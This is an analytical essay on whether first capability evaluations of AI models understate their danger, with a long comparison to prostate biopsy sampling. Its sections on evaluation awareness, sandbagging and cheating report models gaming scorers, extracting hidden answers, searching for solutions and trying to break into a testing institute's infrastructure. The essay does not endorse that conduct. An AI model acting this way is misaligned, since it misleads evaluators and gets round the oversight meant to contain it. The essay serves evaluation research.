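The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that they sandbag on them. OpenAI said in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that more capable models are better at spotting artificial environments, which could lead testers to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the clues include inconsistent responses from simulated tools, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. Newer models may therefore recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

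Other companies' models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the figure doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed or by how much.

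The best measurements so far of how models behave when they recognize a test come from Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They tested whether six models, acting as agents, respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae reported, although a model trying to impress the testers should have behaved better. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, but only 5% to 24% of real ones.

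Recognising the test didn't seem to be the cause, since telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Its beliefs about what the test measured mattered much more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. This correlation could have other causes, but when Hsu and Arnesen told models the right or wrong objective directly, performance moved substantially in opposite directions.

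A smaller experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the researcher added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed. The added line revealed something about the test's purpose, as well as the fact that it was a test. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and the researcher calls the findings very tentative.

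These experiments suggest that a model could get a low capability score by misunderstanding what the testers want, without intending to deceive anyone. For example, it might stop short of breaking into a practice system because it thinks the test is about restraint. Testers can easily check for this by stating the objective in plain words and seeing whether the score rises. The experiments measured propensity, so they don't show that models hide dangerous abilities.

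There is little direct evidence that models sandbag on capability tests unprompted. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces, but doesn't present this as behavior Anthropic had observed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worried about sandbagging because GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. Redwood Research lists a departure from the trend as one sign to look for, but a slight drop could equally come from chance or a change in training, and thezvi says the concern is mostly a general one.

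METR used an automated monitor to check GPT-5's reasoning for sandbagging in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. People who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested and changed its approach according to the kind of test it inferred. Once, it correctly named the task METR had given it. METR also identified at least seven tasks on which the model always failed and, after classifying the failures, was confident that they reflected real limits on the model's ability.

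How reassuring this is depends on whether METR would have noticed sandbagging. The testers in AISI's exercise did badly at detecting it even though they were looking for it, but they faced models that had been trained to fool them and didn't reason about their strategy in writing. METR could read GPT-5's reasoning on some tests, which made its search easier. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR judged that GPT-5 was probably far from being able to fake its test results undetected, but that a sufficiently capable model could do so. It said testers would need stronger fine-tuning and more targeted tests as models approached dangerous levels of capability.

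## Do first tests always err on the low side?

Too few attempts, low token limits, weak scaffolds and refusals all push scores down, but this doesn't mean that a first test always understates how dangerous a model is. A score could be a lower bound on how well the model could do on the tasks in the test, which is different from a lower bound on how much harm it could do in the world.

First tests mostly err on the low side for the tasks they cover, but a success rate from a few runs can be too high by luck. For example, a model with a true success rate of 15% has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least three times in ten attempts, which would give a measured rate of 30% or more.

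A first test can underestimate how well a model does on the test tasks and still overestimate the real danger, because the tasks may be easier than real attacks. Suppose testers record a 40% success rate on practice networks, and a better scaffold would have raised it to 60%. Even with that scaffold, the model would break into only 15% of real, defended networks. The 40% score is then 20 points too low for the practice networks and 25 points too high for the real ones. If the testers found the better scaffold and still read the score as an estimate of real danger, their error would grow from 25 points to 45.

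*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that a model can complete the task if, and only if, it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that the scoring software records a success if, and only if, the model completed the task. A failure of either condition can make the score too high or too low. For example, a model without the capability may find the answer in a file, or the software may reject a correct solution.

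### Cheating

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor searched the records of cyber tests on five models. All five had tried to cheat unprompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise and probed the test software for the flag. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

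These figures count all detected attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. If every detected attempt had worked and gone unnoticed, cheating would have added at most 7.8 percentage points to Mythos Preview's average score and 14.1 to GPT-5.4's, though the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes scores and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has gone undetected. The study is therefore good evidence that models try to cheat, but not that AISI's published scores are too high.

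Without that checking, testers would have little evidence of cheating. When AISI asked about their behaviour, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often showed no sign of the cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases.

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counted the runs in its old test records in which a model solved the task by cheating. According to Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, these made up at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and 4.8% on a private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, models solved the task by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%.

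The CVE-Bench cheats show how a scorer can overstate a model's skill. GPT-4o was supposed to trap a server in an endless loop by sending it a specially formed request. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring software checked only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success. Flooding a server is a real attack, but it takes much less skill than exploiting the flaw. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that how much scores are inflated depends heavily on how well the testers built the test. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports that agents' success rates fell when the benchmark's developers closed two such gaps.

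Cheating had a far larger effect when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts such runs:

- As failures, which is METR's usual rule: about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
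- Left out altogether: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes: more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The results differ so much partly because the suite has few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

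A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model's score too low, and counting it as a success can make the score too high. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by closing the loophole and running the task again.

Cheating can also be evidence of danger in itself. AISI gave a model a cyber task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure infrastructure, but the score alone would have shown only a failed task.

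### Leaked answers and missing defenders

A model may have seen the answers during training, which can inflate its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Private tasks, such as those AISI and Irregular use for much of their cyber testing, carry less of this risk.

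A model may also find the answers during the test. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a Cybench challenge and copied the flag from it. Real attackers look things up too, so internet access isn't unfair in itself. CAISI objects only when a model uses information that wouldn't exist in the real situation. A network that no one has broken into would have no published walkthrough.

Practice networks can also be easier than real ones because nobody defends them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to several simulated networks. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on the undefended networks and 0% to 55% of the time on the defended ones. On a simulated military network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attackers out of all 15 machines. On a company network, it only slowed them down and reduced the number of machines they took over by 45%.

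These results are good evidence that a score from an undefended range can greatly overstate the threat to a defended network. They don't provide a standard correction, because the effect varied widely and human defenders may do better or worse than AI ones. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past a machine's defences, but they left warning signs that a security team could have noticed.

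An undefended range better represents a company that has nobody watching its network. Some real systems may even be easier targets than the tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made in the same system. RAND suggests that agents may break into partly repaired systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks indicate.

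### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had access to an equipped laboratory, but nobody received protocols or any training beyond safety and a four-hour introduction to AI models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers.

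The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

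Results on individual steps were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. It suggests that a modest benefit is likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for these users and models.

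Models of this generation had outperformed experts on some biology question sets. Hong and colleagues suggest that such sets overstate the help a novice would get, because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, for example, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

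A question set can therefore give an accurate lower bound on a model's knowledge and still overstate how much the model would help a novice. The trial doesn't show that the question set overstates the help to a trained biologist, who could spot the mistakes.

The trial was in effect a first test, with a small sample and limited elicitation, and it may also have understated what novices could achieve with AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and more skilled prompting might have helped. The models all dated from August 2025 or earlier, and participants had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

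The result may not carry over to cybersecurity either, where RAND's title states the opposite for novices. An AI agent can carry out a network attack itself, but a person still has to do the laboratory work by hand.

### Faulty test items

OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified also found faults that push scores down. Engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify. One test rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", though the description didn't specify that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request.

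The faulty problems made up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress had slowed, and the faulty problems were probably responsible for much of the slowdown, but someone who knew only the scores might have concluded that models were reaching the limit of their ability.

OpenAI's engineers looked only at problems the model had trouble with, so they were bound to find mostly faults that push scores down. METR (2026) instead examined solutions that had passed the same benchmark. Four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, as The Decoder reported. METR found that maintainers would not accept roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests. This suggests that a pass on this benchmark overstates how useful the code is.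 METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, so even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Those passes may include correct solutions that happened to satisfy a bad test, as well as incomplete solutions that should have failed.

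The choice of tasks can also distort scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that benchmark designers often pick tasks that current models do badly on, which makes the models look worse compared with people. Automatic scoring can have the opposite effect. METR (2026) notes that developers can also train models on any automatically scored task, so models may do better on such tasks than on messier real work.

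### How common is understatement?

Some first tests missed a great deal of a model's capability, such as the tests of GPT-4 Turbo before the Naptime scaffold. But published cases are a biased sample, because a large change makes a better paper or blog post than a second test that found nothing new.

Suppose researchers retest 1,000 models and find that the first test seriously understated 100 of them. If they publish 80% of those surprising results and 5% of the other 900, then 80 of the 125 published results will show serious understatement. That is a rate of 64%, when the true rate is 10%. These percentages are invented, and the published rate could instead be too low if developers withheld retests that made their models look more dangerous.

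The design of a retest can introduce bias too. If testers retest only the models with surprisingly low scores, the second scores will tend to be higher by chance. If they keep the higher of the two scores, the retest can never correct a first score that was too high. Studies of token limits have a similar bias, because an attempt that succeeded under a low limit still counts as a success under a higher one.

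To measure how often first tests understate a model's capabilities, researchers would have to choose the models before knowing any results. They would then retest the exact same version of each model with more tasks, attempts, compute and elicitation. They would also check the successes in both rounds for cheating and publish every result, including scores that fell. They would need many models, because even if 20 models first tested below a threshold and none crossed it in the second round, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 14%. Estimating how often tests understate danger would also require evidence from outside the test, such as laboratory trials and attacks on defended networks.

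Nobody seems to have published such a study for dangerous capabilities. METR probably came closest in January 2026, when it revised its task suite, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and listed old and new figures together for seven of them. The estimates for five newer models rose by between 7% and 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If each estimate had been equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would have risen about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that first estimates are generally too low.

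METR also changed its tasks and its testing software at the same time. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and revised 53, generally because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to game. When it moved five models to the new software but kept the old tasks, two of the estimates rose and three fell. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

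*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a much larger survey, but of a different problem. It examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models and found that most used models well behind the best available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that gave their test dates, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates. The survey suggests that academic papers often give an outdated picture of what AI can do. It doesn't show that the papers underestimated the models they tested, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests.

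Later results are also scarce. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,302 evaluations on subjects such as fairness that developers published when a model was released, and only 191 that they published afterwards. If the pattern is similar for dangerous capabilities, few early results will have later ones to compare them with.

In the table, "down" means that the error makes a model look less capable or dangerous than it is, and "up" means the opposite.

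| Source of error | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Down for whether a model can ever do a task; either way for its success rate | Strong; follows from the arithmetic |
| Low token limit | Down | Strong in cybersecurity and mathematics; little effect on some other tests |
| Weak scaffold or missing tools | Down | Strong in individual cases; typical size unknown |
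| Refusals counted as failures | Down | Strong in biology |
| Sandbagging | Down | Strong in models trained to do it; little direct evidence otherwise |
| Scoring that rejects correct solutions | Down | Strong; audits of two coding benchmarks |
| Tasks chosen because models fail them | Down in comparison with people | Weak; plausible, but the size is unknown |
| Cheating counted as failure | Down | Moderate; clear in principle, with a possibly large effect in one evaluation |
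| Cheating counted as success | Up | Strong that it happens; the effect ranges from tiny to very large |
| Answers leaked in training or during the test | Up | Strong for public benchmarks; less of a risk with private tasks |
| Scoring that accepts incomplete work | Up | Strong in software; less clear elsewhere |
| No active defenders | Up for well-defended targets | Moderate; large effects, but with AI defenders on simulated networks |
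| Question sets used to predict help to novices | Up | Moderate; one trial, with wide intervals and models from 2025 |
| Mistakes in the statistical analysis | Either | One clear case, which pushed scores up |

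## Is an AI test like a biopsy, and where does the comparison fail?

Nobody knows how often a first test of an AI model misses a dangerous capability, but urologists have measured how often a first prostate biopsy misses aggressive cancer. A doctor uses hollow needles to take thin cores of tissue from the prostate, usually ten to twelve. A pathologist then grades any cancer in the cores, from grade group 1 (the least aggressive) to grade group 5.

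Twelve cores, each 1 mm thick and 17 mm long, would hold about 0.16 ml of tissue, or a third of 1% of a 48 ml prostate. The needles may therefore miss a tumour completely, or hit only its milder part if it is more aggressive in one place than another. According to *Role of Systematic Biopsy in the Era of Targeted Biopsy*, a standard biopsy misses an existing cancer an estimated 25% to 40% of the time.

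Many men with low-grade prostate cancer choose monitoring, called active surveillance, over surgery or radiotherapy, which can cause incontinence and erectile problems. Doctors repeat blood tests, scans and biopsies, and offer treatment if they find more serious disease. If the first biopsy missed an aggressive tumour, monitoring may be the wrong choice, so doctors often offer a confirmatory biopsy within about a year. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) explains that European guidelines now let doctors skip the confirmatory biopsy if they scanned the prostate before the first one and took cores from in and around any suspicious area.

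### How often a second biopsy finds more

Bosco, Cozzi and colleagues (2016), in *Confirmatory biopsy for the assessment of prostate cancer*, reviewed 166 men at a London hospital whose first biopsy had found only grade group 1 cancer. In that biopsy, doctors had taken twelve cores through the wall of the rectum. For the confirmatory biopsy, a median of six months later, they went in through the skin behind the scrotum and sampled the front, middle and back of the gland. They found a higher grade in 56 men (34%). Of these, 42 had grade group 2, which some men can still safely monitor, and 14 (8.5% of all the men) had grade group 3 or above.

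The second biopsy also found no cancer in 36 men whose first biopsy had found it, even though the second was more thorough. Its needles presumably missed small tumours that the earlier ones had hit.

In Los Angeles, doctors used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to guide the confirmatory biopsy. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Guided Confirmatory Biopsy for Initiating Active Surveillance of Prostate Cancer* (Jayadevan, Felker and colleagues, 2019) reports that 517 of 606 men had grade group 2 or lower at confirmation. That leaves up to 89 men (15%) with grade group 3 or above, which was too serious for monitoring. The researchers followed 332 of the remaining men for a median of 3.9 years, and 39 (11.7%) reached grade group 3 or above. The rate was 23.3% among the 43 men with grade group 2 at confirmation and 7.9% among those whose confirmatory biopsy had found no cancer. A confirmatory biopsy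 that found no cancer was therefore reassuring, but it didn't rule out serious disease.

A good scan before the first biopsy doesn't always prevent these errors. In *Value of a confirmatory re‐biopsy* (Gabb and Gnanapragasam, 2024), all 40 men had an MRI scan before diagnosis, yet the second biopsy raised the grade in 15 (37.5%) and lowered it in 6. With so few men, the true rate of upgrading could be from about 24% to 53%.

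### Missed at diagnosis or developed later

When a later biopsy finds more serious cancer, either the first biopsy missed it or the cancer has progressed since. Gabb and Gnanapragasam warn that doctors who find a missed tumour late will wrongly record it as progression.

In *Comparison of biopsy under‐sampling and annual progression using hidden markov models* (2020), Li, Denton and colleagues estimated how much each explanation contributes. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model of something that changes over time and can be observed only through imperfect tests. Here, each man's cancer is in either a favourable or a non-favourable state, and some men move from the first to the second each year. Biopsies and blood tests give uncertain evidence about the state, while examining the whole prostate establishes it for men who have the prostate removed. The researchers searched for the rates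 of missed disease, progression and test error that best explained the records of four large groups of patients.

| Patient group | Missed at diagnosis | Progressed each year | Biopsy sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 5.8% | 6.9% | 72% |
| International PRIAS study | 6.5% | 8.4% | 76% |
| University of Toronto | 7.7% | 10.2% | 79% |
| University of California, San Francisco | 8.1% | 12.2% | 74% |

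Sensitivity is the share of men with non-favourable cancer whose biopsy shows it. Specificity, the share of the other men whose biopsy correctly shows no such cancer, was above 99% in every group.

Among 1,000 men with the Johns Hopkins rates, assuming none leave the programme, about 58 have serious disease that the first biopsy missed. Of the other 942, about 65 develop it within a year. A biopsy at the end of that year detects the disease in about 89 of these 123 men and misses it in about 34. About 42 of the 89 had the disease all along and 47 developed it later, but the biopsy result doesn't show which group a man belongs to.

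The pattern over several years does help separate the two. At these rates, yearly biopsies would find about 89 men in the first year, 68 in the second and 60 in the third. The number falls slowly because new cases keep appearing. If all 123 men had instead been serious cases from the start and nobody progressed, the first year's total would be the same, but the next two would be about 25 and 7.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier model of the Johns Hopkins patients that assumed no progression, so it treated every later finding as an initial miss. It estimated that 20% to 31% of men were misclassified at diagnosis. Another study assumed that biopsies were perfect, which makes every later finding look like progression.

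A hidden Markov model of this kind also assumes that each biopsy has the same chance of finding a serious tumour, whatever the earlier ones found. That would be wrong for a tumour where the usual needles rarely reach. The rates in the table imply that a biopsy six months after diagnosis would find more serious disease in about 7% to 10% of men, but the London doctors found it in 34%. The different biopsy route probably contributed to this gap, though their patients may also have been at higher risk. Repeating one kind of test is a good way to estimate how often it misses by chance, but a poor way to estimate how much it can never find.

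### Testing last year's model again

The same distinction applies to an AI model that scores higher on a later test. But AI testers can test the earlier version again, while a doctor can't take more biopsy cores from a prostate as it was a year ago.

Suppose a model scores 20% on its first test. A year later, a newer version scores 50% with a better scaffold. The testers then run both versions with both scaffolds:

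| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 35% |
| New version | 25% | 50% |

With the new scaffold, the old version scores 35%, so the first test had left at least 15 points of its ability unmeasured. The newer version accounts for the other 15 points of the rise. If testers compared the versions on the old scaffold, they would attribute only 5 points to the newer version and 25 to the scaffold. The splits differ because the newer version benefits more from the better scaffold, much as newer models tend to benefit more from large token budgets. Both splits are valid, but the top row shows what the first test missed. Without results for the older version, testers may not know how much of a seemingly new skill it already had, as with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

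If nobody had invented the better scaffold by the time of the first test, the testers weren't at fault for missing those 15 points, but the scaffold still adds to what users can do. Biopsies have no close equivalent, since a new kind of needle doesn't make an old tumour more dangerous.

### What carries over

None of these medical studies discusses AI, so their lessons for AI testing are analogies rather than research findings. For example, finding no problem in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. In the Johns Hopkins example, about 12% of the men have serious disease just before the one-year biopsy, and about 4% of those with a clear biopsy still have it. The remaining risk is low mainly because the starting risk was fairly low. If half the men had started with serious disease, a clear biopsy would leave the risk at about 22%. Doctors can make this calculation because they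 have estimates of both the starting risk and the biopsy's sensitivity, while AI testers usually have neither.

Changing where the samples come from also helps. Bosco and colleagues describe a study that combined biopsies through the rectum and through the skin. Repeating the biopsy through the rectum reclassified 8% to 22% of men as having clinically important cancer, while going in through the skin reclassified 41% to 85%. The number of cores may explain part of the difference. The AI equivalent of a new route is a different scaffold or kind of task, which may reveal more than further attempts with the original set-up.

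Aiming the needles also helps, but the evidence is less consistent. Lodder, Remmers and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Omit Systematic Biopsies in Men with a Positive MRI*, examined 650 repeat biopsies in men with a suspicious area on their scan. Doctors took cores both from that area and in a standard pattern across the gland. The targeted cores showed a higher grade in 191 biopsies and the standard ones in 148, even though targeting typically takes three to five cores and the standard pattern about twelve. But 47 upgrades appeared only in the standard cores. In the Los Angeles study, targeted cores alone found 41% of the serious upgrades and standard cores alone found 45%, so dropping either method would have meant missing a large share.

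*Modern Imaging and the Future of Prostate Biopsy* explains that targeting works only if the tumour shows up on the scan, the radiologist reads the scan correctly, and the doctor gets the needle into the right part of the tumour. AI testers have no comparable scan to guide them, but they can choose tasks that resemble a particular threat or return to tasks on which the model nearly succeeded. The Los Angeles doctors did something similar by taking new cores from places where they had found cancer before. They took such cores from 34 men at the biopsy that found a serious upgrade, and in 22 of these men the higher grade appeared only in those cores. Testers still need a broad suite, because a test aimed at known weaknesses can't find one that nobody suspects.

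Extra samples also bring diminishing returns. Li and colleagues simulated three biopsy schedules for men diagnosed at 50 and monitored until 75. With the Johns Hopkins rates, the lightest schedule used an average of 5.3 biopsies and found serious disease 22.9 months late. A schedule averaging 7.1 biopsies cut the delay to 13.9 months, or about 5 months for each extra biopsy. Yearly biopsies raised the average to 12.6 and cut the delay to 4.5 months, or less than 2 months for each extra biopsy. Repeated attempts at one AI task follow a similar pattern, but larger token budgets don't always bring diminishing returns, as the results on "The Last Ones" showed.

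### A gland has edges

A prostate is a bounded object, so doctors can sample all of it if they take enough cores. In a large British trial of MRI scans, they put needles in every 5 mm across the gland. *The concordance between the volume hotspot and the grade hotspot* gives this method an estimated sensitivity of about 95% for clinically significant cancer, compared with examining the gland after removal. The method works so well because the widest gap between needles on a 5 mm square grid is the diagonal, about 7.1 mm, so a round tumour wider than that can't fit between them.

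AI testers can't lay a grid over the things a model might do. Nobody has a complete list of possible cyber attacks or an agreed way to measure how different two attacks are. We can't say whether AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks cover half of the relevant skills or a hundredth of them. Another 71 tasks would double the suite but might add almost nothing to its coverage if they closely resembled the first set.

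Testers can define a population of tasks themselves. They could list every flaw in a public catalogue, or every network that a program such as *RangeFactory* can generate, and draw tasks from the list at random. A run of failures would then put an upper bound on the share of the list that the model could solve. But the bound applies only to the list, and an attacker can choose a task that isn't on it.

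### Nobody can examine the whole model

After surgery to remove the prostate, a pathologist can grade the cancer from the whole gland and compare that grade with the biopsy's. This gives researchers a reference standard, a more reliable result to check the biopsy against. *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy* (Pasecinic, Novacescu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that made this comparison. In a British registry of 17,598 operations, the two grades matched in 58.9% of cases, while the removed gland had a higher grade in 25.5% and a lower one in 15.6%.

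Biopsies can overstate a cancer as well as understate it. Pasecinic and colleagues report that adding targeted cores to standard ones lowers the odds that the grade found at surgery will be higher than the biopsy grade, but roughly doubles the odds that it will be lower. Sampling the most suspicious spot probably makes the rest of the cancer seem worse than it is. AI tests are often meant to find the most dangerous thing a model can do, so this bias matters less for them, provided nobody mistakes the result for typical performance.

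Even surgery is an imperfect standard, because men who have the operation aren't typical of those who choose monitoring, and because the grading rules affect the result. In one set of 9,703 operations, clinically significant upgrading fell from 24.0% to 19.5% when researchers graded the same cancers with the newer five-group system.

Still, AI testers have nothing as good, because no examination reveals everything a model can do. They therefore can't calculate a sensitivity for a cyber suite like the biopsy's 72%. A later success can prove that the first test missed an ability, but testers have no way to prove that a test found them all. The closest substitute is a model in which researchers have deliberately hidden a known ability, as in the sandbagging exercise. Testers can count how many of these abilities they find, though they may be easier or harder to find than abilities that nobody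 hid on purpose.

### The test can change the result

A tumour doesn't become harder to find because a doctor is looking for it. Whether a biopsy misses it depends on where the needles go, what the scan shows and how the pathologist reads the tissue. An AI model, however, may refuse a task, misunderstand its purpose or, in principle, hold back on it. A hundred attempts with one prompt could then all fail for the same reason, and taking more samples would not help.

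Elicitation can also increase the ability it is supposed to measure, for example when a prompt includes a plan or further training teaches the model something new. This is like a deeper biopsy needle making a tumour more aggressive. If attackers could supply the same help, the higher score is still the right one for judging the danger.

To find out whether training revealed an ability or taught it, testers could give the same training to a weaker model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If the weaker model improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability. If only the stronger model improves, it may have had the ability already, though it could also just learn faster.

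Models are much easier to test repeatedly than patients. Biopsies are painful and can cause infections, so doctors limit how many they do. Testers can run a thousand copies of a model at once, each starting from the same state, and no attempt affects the next. Time, money and access still limit how many attempts they can make.

### Users go on testing after release

Doctors might take a dozen biopsies from one patient over 25 years, whereas millions of people may use the same AI model after release, with tasks, tools and budgets that the testers never tried.

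A missed capability can also cause harm sooner than a missed cancer. Lodder and colleagues cite research suggesting that a delay of up to a year in finding a significant prostate cancer is unlikely to worsen the outcome. Doctors keep monitoring the patient and can still treat him. A capability that testers missed is available to users on the day of release, and the first person to find it may be someone who wants to misuse it. The developer can restrict access afterwards, unless it has published the weights.

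More serious test results don't always lead to serious harm in either field. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues describe a group of 2,155 monitored men in which an estimated 43% had a higher grade on a later biopsy within ten years, while 1.4% had cancer that spread and 0.1% died of prostate cancer. This is partly because about half of the men were treated. The harm from a newly discovered AI capability will likewise depend on both how dangerous the capability is and how quickly the developer responds.

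### Software, drugs and manufactured goods

On some of these points, three other kinds of testing are more like AI testing than biopsies are, though these comparisons are also analogies, not research findings.

Software testing is a better comparison than a biopsy for the unlimited range of tasks. Even a simple program has more possible inputs than anyone could try, so programmers choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures and generate others at random. They can restore the program to its starting state, repeat a failure exactly and rerun old tests on each new version. Some also plant faults on purpose to see how many their tests catch, which is much like hiding an ability in a model. But programmers can measure how much of the code their tests have run, and they can sometimes prove that a small program meets its specification. Neither method has a useful equivalent for a language model,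 because almost any prompt runs most of the same calculations and no specification lists what the model is unable to do.

Drug testing is a better comparison for release. A company tries a new drug on a few thousand people, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects once far more people are taking it. If none of 3,000 trial participants has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a million patients would have about 1,000 cases. People don't generally regard the trial as a failure for missing a risk that small, because they expect monitoring to continue. The comparison is weaker when people misuse a model deliberately. Patients don't try to bring on side effects, and their doctors have good reason to report them, whereas someone who finds a way to attack a network with an AI model has good reason to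 keep it secret.

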